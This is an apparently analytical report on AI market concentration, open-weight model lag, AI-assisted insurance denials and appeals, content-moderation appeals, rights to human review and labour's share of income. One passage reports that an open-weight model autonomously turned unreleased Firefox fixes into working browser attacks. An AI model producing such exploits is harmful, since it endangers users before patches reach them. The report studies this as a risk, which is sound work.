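Most organisations pay a developer or a cloud company to use a model, and never deal with the owners of chips. Reliable market shares for models are hard to find because developers don't report usage in a comparable way. OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests on to many models, publishes its own figures. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, led in text requests. In an older OpenRouter snapshot, apparently from 2025, xAI led with 28.6% of tokens, followed by Google with 19.6%, Anthropic with 13.2% and OpenAI with 9.5%, while DeepSeek had 5.4%.

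The two snapshots count different things, but the change at the top suggests that OpenRouter's customers switch models easily. These customers are hardly typical, since people use OpenRouter largely because it makes switching easy. Its data also exclude nearly everyone who uses a chatbot directly, including most of OpenAI's roughly one billion users.

Counting tokens also distorts market share because token prices vary widely. According to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese developers of open-weight models increased their share of tracked tokens from almost nothing to more than half in twelve months, but tokens from premium models cost 10 to 30 times as much. If half of all tokens cost 20 times as much as the other half, the expensive half brings in about 95% of the revenue.

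Another measure is what a customer would give up by leaving its supplier. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, so its developer can't later withdraw it from people who have a copy. If the best open-weight model is nearly as good as the best closed one, a hospital has a fallback when its supplier raises prices or changes the model. Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now.

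*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag between closed and open models on 17 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each benchmark, it sets a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between a closed model first reaching each score and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

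Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, and its *Open-weight models* adds a separate index for hacking and other cyber skills. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have run their own tests.

| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
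| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks, 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is worrying because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes it look better than it is. The private results are probably closer to what a customer would experience, and the gap on real work may be larger still. But private results are biased against open models, because testers often run them through outside hosts, whose technical faults can lower the scores. A lag of six to ten months seems a reasonable guess for demanding work.

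Whether that lag is short enough depends on the customer. A hospital that summarises letters can probably use a model that is several months old, but a company that sells a coding agent may lose its customers if it does. Leaving a provider also requires compute. An organisation that downloads a large model will often have to rent chips from the same few cloud companies. Smaller models can avoid this, and Epoch found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer hardware matched the best systems of a year earlier.

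The fallback also depends on developers continuing to release their models. For the period since mid-2024, *How far behind are open models?* finds nearly the same results when it counts only Chinese open models, so Chinese companies have provided most of the best alternatives for about two years. If they stopped releasing models, their old ones would remain available, but the lag would grow by a month every month.

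### What follows from concentration

If a few companies own most of the compute, an outage, bankruptcy or policy change at one of them can affect thousands of organisations that depend on it without having chosen it directly. People who worry about extreme power concentration add that these companies could acquire power that others can't match, though shares of compute don't show who inside a company is allowed to use its best unreleased models.

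Others see an advantage in having only a few large firms. A government that wants to know who is training powerful models can more easily require reports from five companies than from 5,000. This works only if the government is able and willing to stand up to them, and large firms can use some of their wealth to gain political influence. A government that can order five companies to stop dangerous work can also order them to stop serving its critics.

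Wide access to AI models also has risks. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. Without human help, the model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers could not do the same with Chrome. A company can block a customer who uses its closed model this way, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

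A short lag helps the hospital that wants to leave its supplier, but it gives software makers less time to fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities. People who mainly fear one actor having too much power will therefore want a short lag, while those who mainly fear many actors who can each do serious damage will want a long one. They disagree about which danger is greater and whom to trust with the power to prevent it, and better data on chips won't settle that.

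The strongest evidence of dependence is the share of compute a developer would lose if its largest supplier cut it off, together with the lag on private tests. The largest user's share matters more than the HHI for judging a catastrophic concentration of power, because the HHI can be modest even when one company is far ahead of the rest. No developer was that far ahead at the end of 2025. OpenAI and DeepMind were too close to rank with confidence, and OpenAI had only about 10% to 15% of the world's running compute.

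### The people whom the systems judge

Compute is a poor guide to how much an AI system affects people's lives. ICE's Hurricane Score and Cigna's screening program would add almost nothing to a count of AI chips, while a system that generates videos for fun can use thousands. A regulator who looked only at the largest users of compute would miss many of the systems used to decide who gets treatment, benefits or a job.

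More competition between suppliers doesn't necessarily help these people. If an insurer replaces a closed model with an open-weight one, the market for models becomes less concentrated, and the insurer depends less on its old supplier. But a patient whose claim the insurer denies using the new model is no better off, because she can't choose another model. The lag measures whether the insurer can leave its supplier, while the patient's options depend on whether she can change insurers or get the decision reversed.

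Concentration can harm a job applicant in a way that shares of compute don't measure. Suppose ten employers screen applicants with software that wrongly rejects a particular qualified applicant 20% of the time. If the ten programs make mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same model in the same way, the chance is 20%, even though the number of employers and their market shares haven't changed. To detect this, a researcher would need to know which models the employers use and how often all of them reject the same person, neither of which can be worked out from the number of chips.

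## Appeals against automated denials and removals

A patient whose insurer relies on a bad model can appeal the insurer's decision, even though she can't replace the model. Health insurers in the United States and online platforms in the European Union (EU) have to publish some figures on how often people win appeals. These are among the few regular statistics on how well people can contest decisions, but they are easy to misread because hardly anyone appeals.

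### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. In 2024, 33 million people got their Medicare coverage through private insurers, under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. Nearly all of them needed *prior authorisation* for some services, meaning the insurer decided before treatment whether to pay.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, analyses figures that insurers send to the government. In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed denials.

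KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. But a new federal rule requires insurers to post only percentages, and it doesn't require the share of denials that people appeal. An insurer that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. The 2024 figures are therefore the latest complete set.

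The rise in the denial rate from 7.7% to 12% doesn't show that insurers became stricter. KFF calculated the first figure from all requests to all insurers, but the second is an average of the largest insurers' rates, weighted by membership. Weighting by membership gives a higher figure because insurers that require more requests tend to deny a smaller share of them. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If the two had the same number of members, their average denial rate would be 8.5% weighted by members but 6.4% weighted by requests. Both insurers issued about 13 denials per 100 members, so Elevance was hardly more lenient than UnitedHealth, even though its denial rate was a third as high.

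None of these figures shows how many denials an AI system recommended, because insurers don't have to report that. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) notes that reports of AI-assisted blanket denials have increased, but the number of reports doesn't show how many such denials there were. KFF thinks AI is probably one reason the median response to a standard request takes only about a day. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to publish how many requests they deny or approve using AI and similar technology.

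KFF's *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post acute care* finds that insurers deny requests for care after a hospital stay, the kind UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool handles, at substantially higher rates than average. An average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, and one in a rehabilitation hospital cost $24,000. Insurers would have a reason to refuse such expensive care even without AI, so the high denial rate is weak evidence about what such tools do.

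### What the reversal rate leaves unknown

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 10% of the denials, and 80% of the appeals succeed. The appeals show that 80 denials were wrong and, if the insurer judged the appeals correctly, that 20 were right. They don't show how many of the other 900 were wrong, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 900 were, to 98%, if all of them were.

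The real numbers for 2024 give a similar range. People appealed about 470,000 denials and got about 380,000 of them overturned, or 9.3% of all denials. They did not appeal the other 3.6 million, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all of those were correct, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong.

Appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they think the case is strong, which makes the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. Patients with money, time and good English may also be more likely to appeal, whatever the merits of the case. The table shows three invented situations that would each produce 100 appeals and 80 reversals.

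| Situation | Wrong denials out of 1,000 | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of correct denials appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients mostly recognise a wrong denial | 200 | 40% | 2.5% |
| Chance decides who appeals | 800 | 10% | 10% |
| Patients with weak cases are the most persistent | 950 | 8.4% | 40% |

Even the lower limit may include some denials that were reasonable when the insurer made them, because, as KFF points out, the first request may have lacked a document. The patient still waited for care that she was entitled to. Appeals also reveal only wrongful denials, because nobody appeals when an insurer wrongly agrees to pay.

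Reversal rates are also a poor way to rank insurers. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials, while Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Kaiser may have made fewer mistakes, or it may have been less willing to admit them. People appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, so there is little evidence either way.

The appeals process also affects the reversal rate. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Insurers in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and in the marketplaces for individual insurance don't face this automatic review. In 2025 they reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed denials, respectively. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look more closely at appeals. If so, their high reversal rate partly reflects a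 better appeals process.

### Why people don't appeal

A patient who doesn't appeal a denial may have accepted it, perhaps after her doctor suggested something else that works. She may not know about the denial or her right to appeal, or an appeal may take too much time and effort. She may also assume she would lose.

CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes a case in which the effort of getting approval mattered. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. This year he made one trip only to learn that he needed approval, and a second for the injection. When his clinic asked him to come in again to fill out a form about how he felt, he didn't go. He had not filed an appeal, so appeal statistics would not include him.

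Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and 80 appeals succeed. Counting only the successful appeals as errors, 8% of all denials were wrong, but the share could be as high as 98% if the 900 unappealed denials were wrong too. The best way to narrow this range is to have clinicians who don't work for the insurer review a random sample of the unappealed denials, using the complete medical records and without knowing the first result. If they reviewed 200 and found that 30, or 15%, were wrong, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 21%. Adding the 80 successful appeals would put the total between roughly 18% and 27% of all denials.

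The inspector general did something similar for a 2022 report, in which physicians and coding experts examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Appeals reversed about 6% of all denials that year. If the two figures are comparable, patients and doctors appealed nearly half of the wrong denials and very few of the correct ones, which is closest to the first row of the table. That is more encouraging than the low appeal rate on its own. But some of the reversals probably came from new documents, in which case people appealed fewer of the wrong denials. The sample is also more than seven years old, and insurers' use of AI has changed a lot since.

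Re-review can separate correct denials from wrong ones, but it can't explain why a patient with a good case stayed silent. For that, researchers would need to contact the people in the sample and run some small experiments:

| Possible reason | What re-review would find | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Mostly correct denials | Ask whether the patient got other care that worked |
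| Ignorance | Some wrong denials | Check whether she received the letter and knows that she can appeal |
| Cost | Some wrong denials | Offer a random half of patients free help with the paperwork |
| Despair | Some wrong denials | Tell a random half how often appeals succeed |

If free help doubles the number of appeals and most of the additional ones succeed, the effort of appealing was keeping people from care they were entitled to. If most of the additional appeals fail, the patients who didn't appeal without help had probably judged their chances well.

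### AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot requires prior authorisation for services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal injections for back pain. Six private contractors review the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, encourages them to use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial.

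A patient can't appeal when a WISeR contractor refuses a request. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim. The doctor must therefore treat the patient first and risk not being paid. Before that, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes, according to the National Law Review. If she gives up and doesn't treat the patient, there is no claim to appeal, so the refusal never appears in the appeal statistics. If CMS reported a very low appeal rate under WISeR, readers could infer almost nothing from it about whether patients agree with the decisions.

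The contractors' pay makes this more important, because they receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, and lose the payment for a denial if it is reversed on appeal. If people appeal 10% of denials and win 80% of those appeals, contractors keep their pay for 92% of denials. CMS's *WISeR payment methodology* argues that contractors have a reason to get the first decision right, because they bear the cost of every resubmission. That reason applies only when doctors resubmit their requests. CMS also reduces the pay of contractors with low quality scores, but only by 5–10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained in a lawsuit.

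Those records also describe serious problems in the first months. Two contractors denied over 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS had promised answers within 72 hours. A third contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready.

Some patients and doctors could hardly have objected, because they didn't get a proper decision. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, Hanson quotes letters in which CMS criticised four of the six contractors. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Virtix, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters. Zyter said its problems were technical and hadn't affected the clinical reviews, and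 Genzeon said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish whether any patient lost necessary care.

In Texas, contractors initially approved about 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites the Washington Post. The review therefore led to approval for 58% of the requests that contractors hadn't approved at first (22 of every 38), so the physicians evidently didn't just confirm the first result. But the figures cover a short period in one state, and they don't show how much of the first decision was the AI's or whether the remaining 16% of requests were rightly refused.

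The strongest evidence on WISeR doesn't use appeals. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University used electronic health records to compare how often patients in the six states and in the rest of the country received the affected services, before and after the pilot began. University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* gives the results:

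| Service | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal injections for back pain | −21% | −9% | −15% |
| Other affected services | −21% | −18% | About −20% |

Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. The comparison is a version of Dahl's subtraction because it estimates how much care people would have received without WISeR. It also includes patients like Curry and people whose doctors never sent a request, neither of whom appear in figures on denials or appeals.

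The study can't show whether the care that patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. The decline also shrank in the second quarter, and co-author Michael Barnett suggests in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors may be adapting quickly. If so, WISeR may create a lot of paperwork and change little about who gets care.

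The study also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because CMS introduced prior authorisation and AI-assisted review at the same time. CMS could measure that effect by randomly assigning some requests to clinicians who work without AI.

In its Federal Register notice announcing the pilot (2025), CMS relied partly on an earlier programme that required prior authorisation for regular ambulance rides. Emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths did not increase under that programme, even though some patients lost their rides. This is a reasonable argument that prior authorisation can prevent waste, and KFF reports that the programme saved about $650 million over four years. But someone who goes without a spinal injection is more likely to be in pain than to die or go to hospital, so tracking only those three outcomes could miss most of the harm from WISeR.

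The pilot is still running. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering its repeal, and a spending bill that would have defunded it stalled in the House. The current spending law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance.

### Removed posts and accounts in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people much easier ways to object than WISeR does. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must tell the user why and whether it used automation. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint using automation alone. The user can also go to court or, usually for little or no money, to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator.

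The table compares the Medicare Advantage figures with ones that the European Commission published for the DSA's first two years.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Platforms in the EU, first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions against people | 4.1 million | More than 10 billion |
| Internal appeals | About 470,000 (11.5%) | About 165 million (under 2%) |
| Reversals | About 380,000 (81% of appeals) | Almost 50 million (30% of appeals) |

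The lower reversal rate doesn't show that platforms make fewer mistakes, because complaining about a removed post takes only a minute or two and people with weak cases have less reason to hold back. The low appeal rate is also hard to interpret, because many of the ten billion decisions concern spam, fake accounts and product listings that nobody would defend. The Commission could make the rates more comparable by publishing them separately for categories such as political posts and suspended personal accounts.

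Very few disputes reach the independent bodies. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. At the average rate over the two years, users of all platforms made about 41 million internal complaints in six months, or more than 20,000 for each of these disputes. People who take a case that far probably care a lot about it, so the 52% can't represent removals in general. Some bodies also decide for the user if the platform doesn't hand over the disputed post, which isn't evidence that the removal was wrong.

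The outside bodies are also weak because their decisions don't bind the platforms. A researcher measuring contestability should therefore count how many posts the platforms restored, as well as how many users won their appeals.

The DSA also requires platforms to estimate the error rate of their automated moderation. Estimates based on random samples avoid the selection problem in appeals. But the platform usually chooses the sample and decides what counts as an error, and it may count a removal as correct because it followed the platform's rule, even if the rule is bad. An outside auditor could check a random subset of the same decisions.

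### A fuller set of figures

Seven published figures, along with random re-review, would give a much better picture of whether people can successfully challenge a system:

| Figure | What to publish | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Share of affected people who received a decision and know about it | Zyter's unsent letters |
| Reasons | Share of decisions with a specific reason that the person can answer | Virtix's blank letters |
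| Appeal rate | Appeals divided by adverse decisions, with both numbers | Whether people use the process |
| Reversal rate | Full and partial reversals, separately for new documents and for mistakes | Whether the first decision was faulty |
| Time | Median and slowest 5%, from the first request to the final result | The request that waited 83 days |
| Outcomes by group | All of the above by income, language, disability and region | Who gives up |
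| Change in the system | Repeat reversals for the same reason, and fixes made | Whether the organisation learns from mistakes |

The time should be measured until the person receives the care or money, or the post is restored. A median of one day for prior authorisation covers only the insurer's first answer. Half of requests take longer, and a patient may have to go through several rounds. Hanson cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington in which procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete needed four to eight weeks just for WISeR approval.

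Figures by group matter because equal reversal rates can hide unequal treatment. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests for care from English speakers and 1,000 from people who speak little English. The first group appeals 20% of the denials, the second appeals 5%, and both win 80% of their appeals. The insurer can truthfully report that it treats both groups' appeals alike, but the first group gets 160 denials reversed and the second only 40.

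Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials in 2024 and more than 90% in 2025. If the same kinds of denial are repeatedly overturned on appeal, Centene could stop issuing them, or ask for any missing documents before it decides. A regulator could require an explanation when an organisation has reversed, for example, 50 decisions for the same reason. Successful appeals would then also help patients who don't appeal.

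Massachusetts has shown how a state can use such data to change its rules. In 2025 the state made insurers submit detailed figures for each type of service. It then banned prior authorisation for a range of services within insurers' networks, including some, such as physical therapy, for which insurers had received many requests and approved nearly all of them. Medicare Advantage data can't yet support similar decisions, because insurers report totals that combine different types of service, such as chemotherapy and wheelchairs. CMS plans to make them report by type of service from 2027.

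Reporting more figures would also give insurers more to game. An insurer could lower its reversal rate by rejecting more appeals, or its appeal rate by making the appeal form longer. It could improve its average response time by approving simple requests instantly while difficult ones wait. Re-review of randomly selected cases is harder to game, provided the insurer doesn't choose the cases or the reviewers.

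### Legal rights to human review

As of December 2026, several laws give people a right to a human decision, a review or at least an explanation.

| Law | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for Medicare Advantage | A physician or other suitable professional reviews denials based on medical need; patients can appeal | In force |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Human intervention and a chance to contest certain decisions that rest solely on automation | In force since 2018 |
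| Digital Services Act | Reasons, a free complaint with human involvement, and access to outside dispute bodies | In force |
| EU AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk systems, and an explanation of their role in certain decisions | EU lawmakers postponed most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A human decides to suspend or dismiss a worker; workers can request a review and get a reply within two weeks | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 |
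| California's law on health insurers | A licensed professional, not AI alone, decides whether care is medically necessary | In force since January 2025 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | For significant decisions, a way to opt out or, in many cases, an appeal to a human | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI law | A route to human review after certain adverse decisions | Legislators replaced the 2024 law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027 |

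The AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but it doesn't create a general right to appeal. The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to a smaller group, mainly delivery riders and drivers who work through apps. If a platform's decision violates a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. A worker's ability to use these rights depends on how quickly her country writes them into its own law.

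US state laws also leave gaps. California's rules for health insurers don't protect Medicare Advantage patients, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans.

The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies on it heavily. A lender therefore can't always avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests, which is an advantage over the American government's "principal basis" test for high-impact AI. But someone still has to show how heavily the lender relies on the score, and applicants rarely have that evidence.

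Most of these laws require a human reviewer but don't set a minimum review time, so they may not prevent reviews as short as those alleged at Cigna. Regulators could ask insurers to report how long reviewers spend on each denial and how many they handle in a day. The planted-error tests proposed for government systems would then show whether reviewers have enough time to catch errors.

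## Labour's share of national income

Workers can bargain over pay and conditions because an employer that needs their work loses money when they stop. This influence doesn't depend on a law, unlike a patient's ability to appeal an insurer's denial. Governments also need workers, whose wages they tax. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the labour share, the part of economic output or income that workers receive as wages and benefits, as a sign of whether people are losing influence to AI.

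The labour share is only a rough guide to bargaining power. A warehouse worker may be indispensable but badly paid because she has no union, and a translator may still earn well in the year before her employer replaces her with software. The argument for tracking it is that employers are unlikely to keep paying most of their income to people they don't need.

### The comparison with oil states

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a "rentier state", a government that lives on income from owning a resource instead of taxing what its people produce. The argument that political scientists built on this idea has three steps:

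1. A government with plenty of oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens.
2. It therefore has less reason to bargain with them, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends it.
3. The government can use the oil money to buy support with jobs and subsidies, and to pay for police to deal with anyone who still objects.

Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other factors.

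*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) extends the argument to claim that if AI does most of the work, states and companies will have less reason to invest in people or listen to them. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike that stops half of all wages would cut its revenue by 40% for as long as the strike lasts. If 80% came from taxes on AI companies and only 20% from taxes on wages, the same strike would cut revenue by 10%, provided the AI companies could keep running.

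The comparison with oil-rich states is inexact because AI revenue goes first to companies, which may be able to move their profits abroad. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing five AI companies depends heavily on those companies and little on its citizens. Oil-rich governments mostly avoided this problem by nationalising the oil.

The main objection is that oil may not have caused the lack of democracy. Countries with weak or repressive governments often fail to develop other industries, so oil makes up a large part of their income whether or not it affects their politics. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic.

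Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies took most of the oil profits until the 1970s, so there was little reason to expect oil to affect democracy before then. They found that oil did hinder democracy in the later period. Whether a country was already democratic when it found oil may also matter. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil, and it still is one.

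The historical evidence supports, at most, the claim that revenue from sources other than citizens is dangerous if the government controls it and institutions are weak. Oil states also provide little evidence about the other worry, that AI could replace the workers governments rely on. Oil gave governments another source of money, but it didn't replace teachers, officials or soldiers. If AI both supplied revenue and replaced these workers, people would lose more leverage than they did in any oil state.

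### Two official shares

The United States publishes two labour shares, which news reports sometimes confuse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) series, which began in 1947, covers businesses outside farming and divides what they pay for labour by the value they add. Pay includes benefits and an estimate for the self-employed (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). Workers received 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026 (BLS, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The other 47.2% includes profit, depreciation (the wear and ageing of equipment), interest, rent and some taxes.

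The other share comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which divides employees' pay by gross domestic income (GDI), all the income the economy generates. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 is on track to be the first year it falls below half since records began in 1929.

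Labour's share of gross domestic income fell from 53.0% in 2021 to 51.7% in 2022, 51.5% in 2023, 51.4% in 2024 and 50.9% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. A further drop to 49.6% would be sharp but plausible. Profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $206 billion in the third, at annual rates, according to the Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Together, these increases made up roughly half of the growth in the whole economy's income over those six months.

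An invented economy with a total income of 100 shows how both shares can be right:

| Sector | Output | Employees' pay | Estimated pay of the self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 76 | 37 | 3 |
| Government and charities | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| Housing that people own and live in | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The BLS method gives (37 + 3)/76, or 52.6%. The BEA method gives (37 + 13)/100, or 50%. Leaving out the work of the self-employed and including housing, which generates income but almost no wages, both lower the BEA's share. Including government raises it, because most of government's measured output is its employees' pay. Figures of 52.8% in one quarter and 49.6% in the next do not show a three-point fall if they come from different methods.

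### The third quarter and the effect of revisions

Labour's share in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* series, which includes farms, fell at an annual rate of 2.9% in the third quarter of 2026. If the share excluding farms fell equally fast from the second quarter's 52.8%, it was about 52.4% in the third. Applying the second- and third-quarter falls to the first quarter's 53.7% gives about 52.6%. Either would be a record low.

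A tenth of a point here or there means little, because the agencies keep revising the data:

| Figure | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BLS labour share, first quarter of 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| BLS labour share, second quarter of 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Growth in unit labour costs, fourth quarter of 2025 | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| BEA employee share, 2024 | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Growth in real GDP, third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

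The BEA's revision to labour's share for 2024 was as large as the fall from 2024 to 2025. The first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 comes from Indeed Hiring Lab, and Quartz (2026) reports a large revision to unit labour costs. A fall over several years is therefore much better evidence than a single record quarter.

### What moved the share in 2026

Unit labour cost is what businesses pay for labour per unit of real (inflation-adjusted) output. The labour share is the same pay divided by the money value of output, which is real output multiplied by its price. So

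labour share = unit labour cost ÷ price of output,

and, for small changes,

growth in labour share ≈ growth in unit labour costs − growth in output prices.

In the third quarter, unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7% and productivity (output per hour) rose at 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In the BEA's first GDP estimate, spending grew at 5.6% and real output at 3.4%, which implies that prices rose at about 2.1%. The labour share should then have fallen at about 0.7 + 2.1 = 2.8%, close to the published 2.9%.

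The same calculation for the second quarter, with cost data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) and output data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives a rather different picture:

| Annual rate of change | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | +2.6% | About +2.9% |
| Productivity | +1.4% | +3.6% |
| Unit labour costs | +1.2% | −0.7% |
| Output prices, inferred from GDP | About +6.4% | About +2.1% |
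| Labour share, from the formula | −5.2% | −2.8% |
| Labour share, as published for all business | −4.9% | −2.9% |

The record low in the second quarter was mostly due to prices. If prices had risen at only 2.1%, with the same unit labour costs, the labour share would have fallen at about 0.9%. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the inflation of that spring and summer to oil. An oil shock, which has nothing to do with AI, can raise producers' profits long before wages catch up.

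The third quarter fits the story about AI better, because businesses produced more per hour and workers got only part of the gain. But hourly pay rose faster than consumer prices, which increased at 2.1% on the BEA's measure, so workers' share fell while the average worker's hourly pay bought slightly more. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this pattern from relative disempowerment, but it also occurs in ordinary quarters of good productivity growth, when pay often lags.

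The BEA's later estimate puts real growth at 4.3% and implies price growth of about 1.8%. If total pay stays as first estimated, the labour share will have fallen by roughly 3.4% instead of 2.9%.

### A fall that began before AI

The BLS labour share fell from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information, to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Most of that ten-point fall happened before generative AI existed. The BEA's series also fell more before ChatGPT was widely used, by 1.3 points between 2021 and 2022 compared with 0.8 points over the next three years.

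GDN Online lists weaker unions, the move of manufacturing to countries with lower wages, automation and possibly AI as causes. Economists have also proposed the rise of "superstar" firms, which pay out a small part of their income as wages because they earn so much per employee. These explanations predict different things, so researchers can test them against each other:

| Cause | What the data should show |
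|---|---|
| Weaker unions | The share falls most where unions lost members |
| Manufacturing moving abroad | The share falls most in industries that compete with imports |
| Superstar firms | Sales move to firms with low labour shares, while the typical firm's share changes little |
| Oil prices | The share drops when prices jump, and partly recovers afterwards |
| AI replacing workers | The share falls after 2022 in firms that use AI heavily, compared with similar firms that don't |

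In a 2020 paper on superstar firms, David Autor and colleagues found that shifts of sales between firms explained much of the fall in labour's share in the United States. Daco thinks the recent productivity gains also largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring and capital spending, and thinks AI has so far mainly increased concentration.

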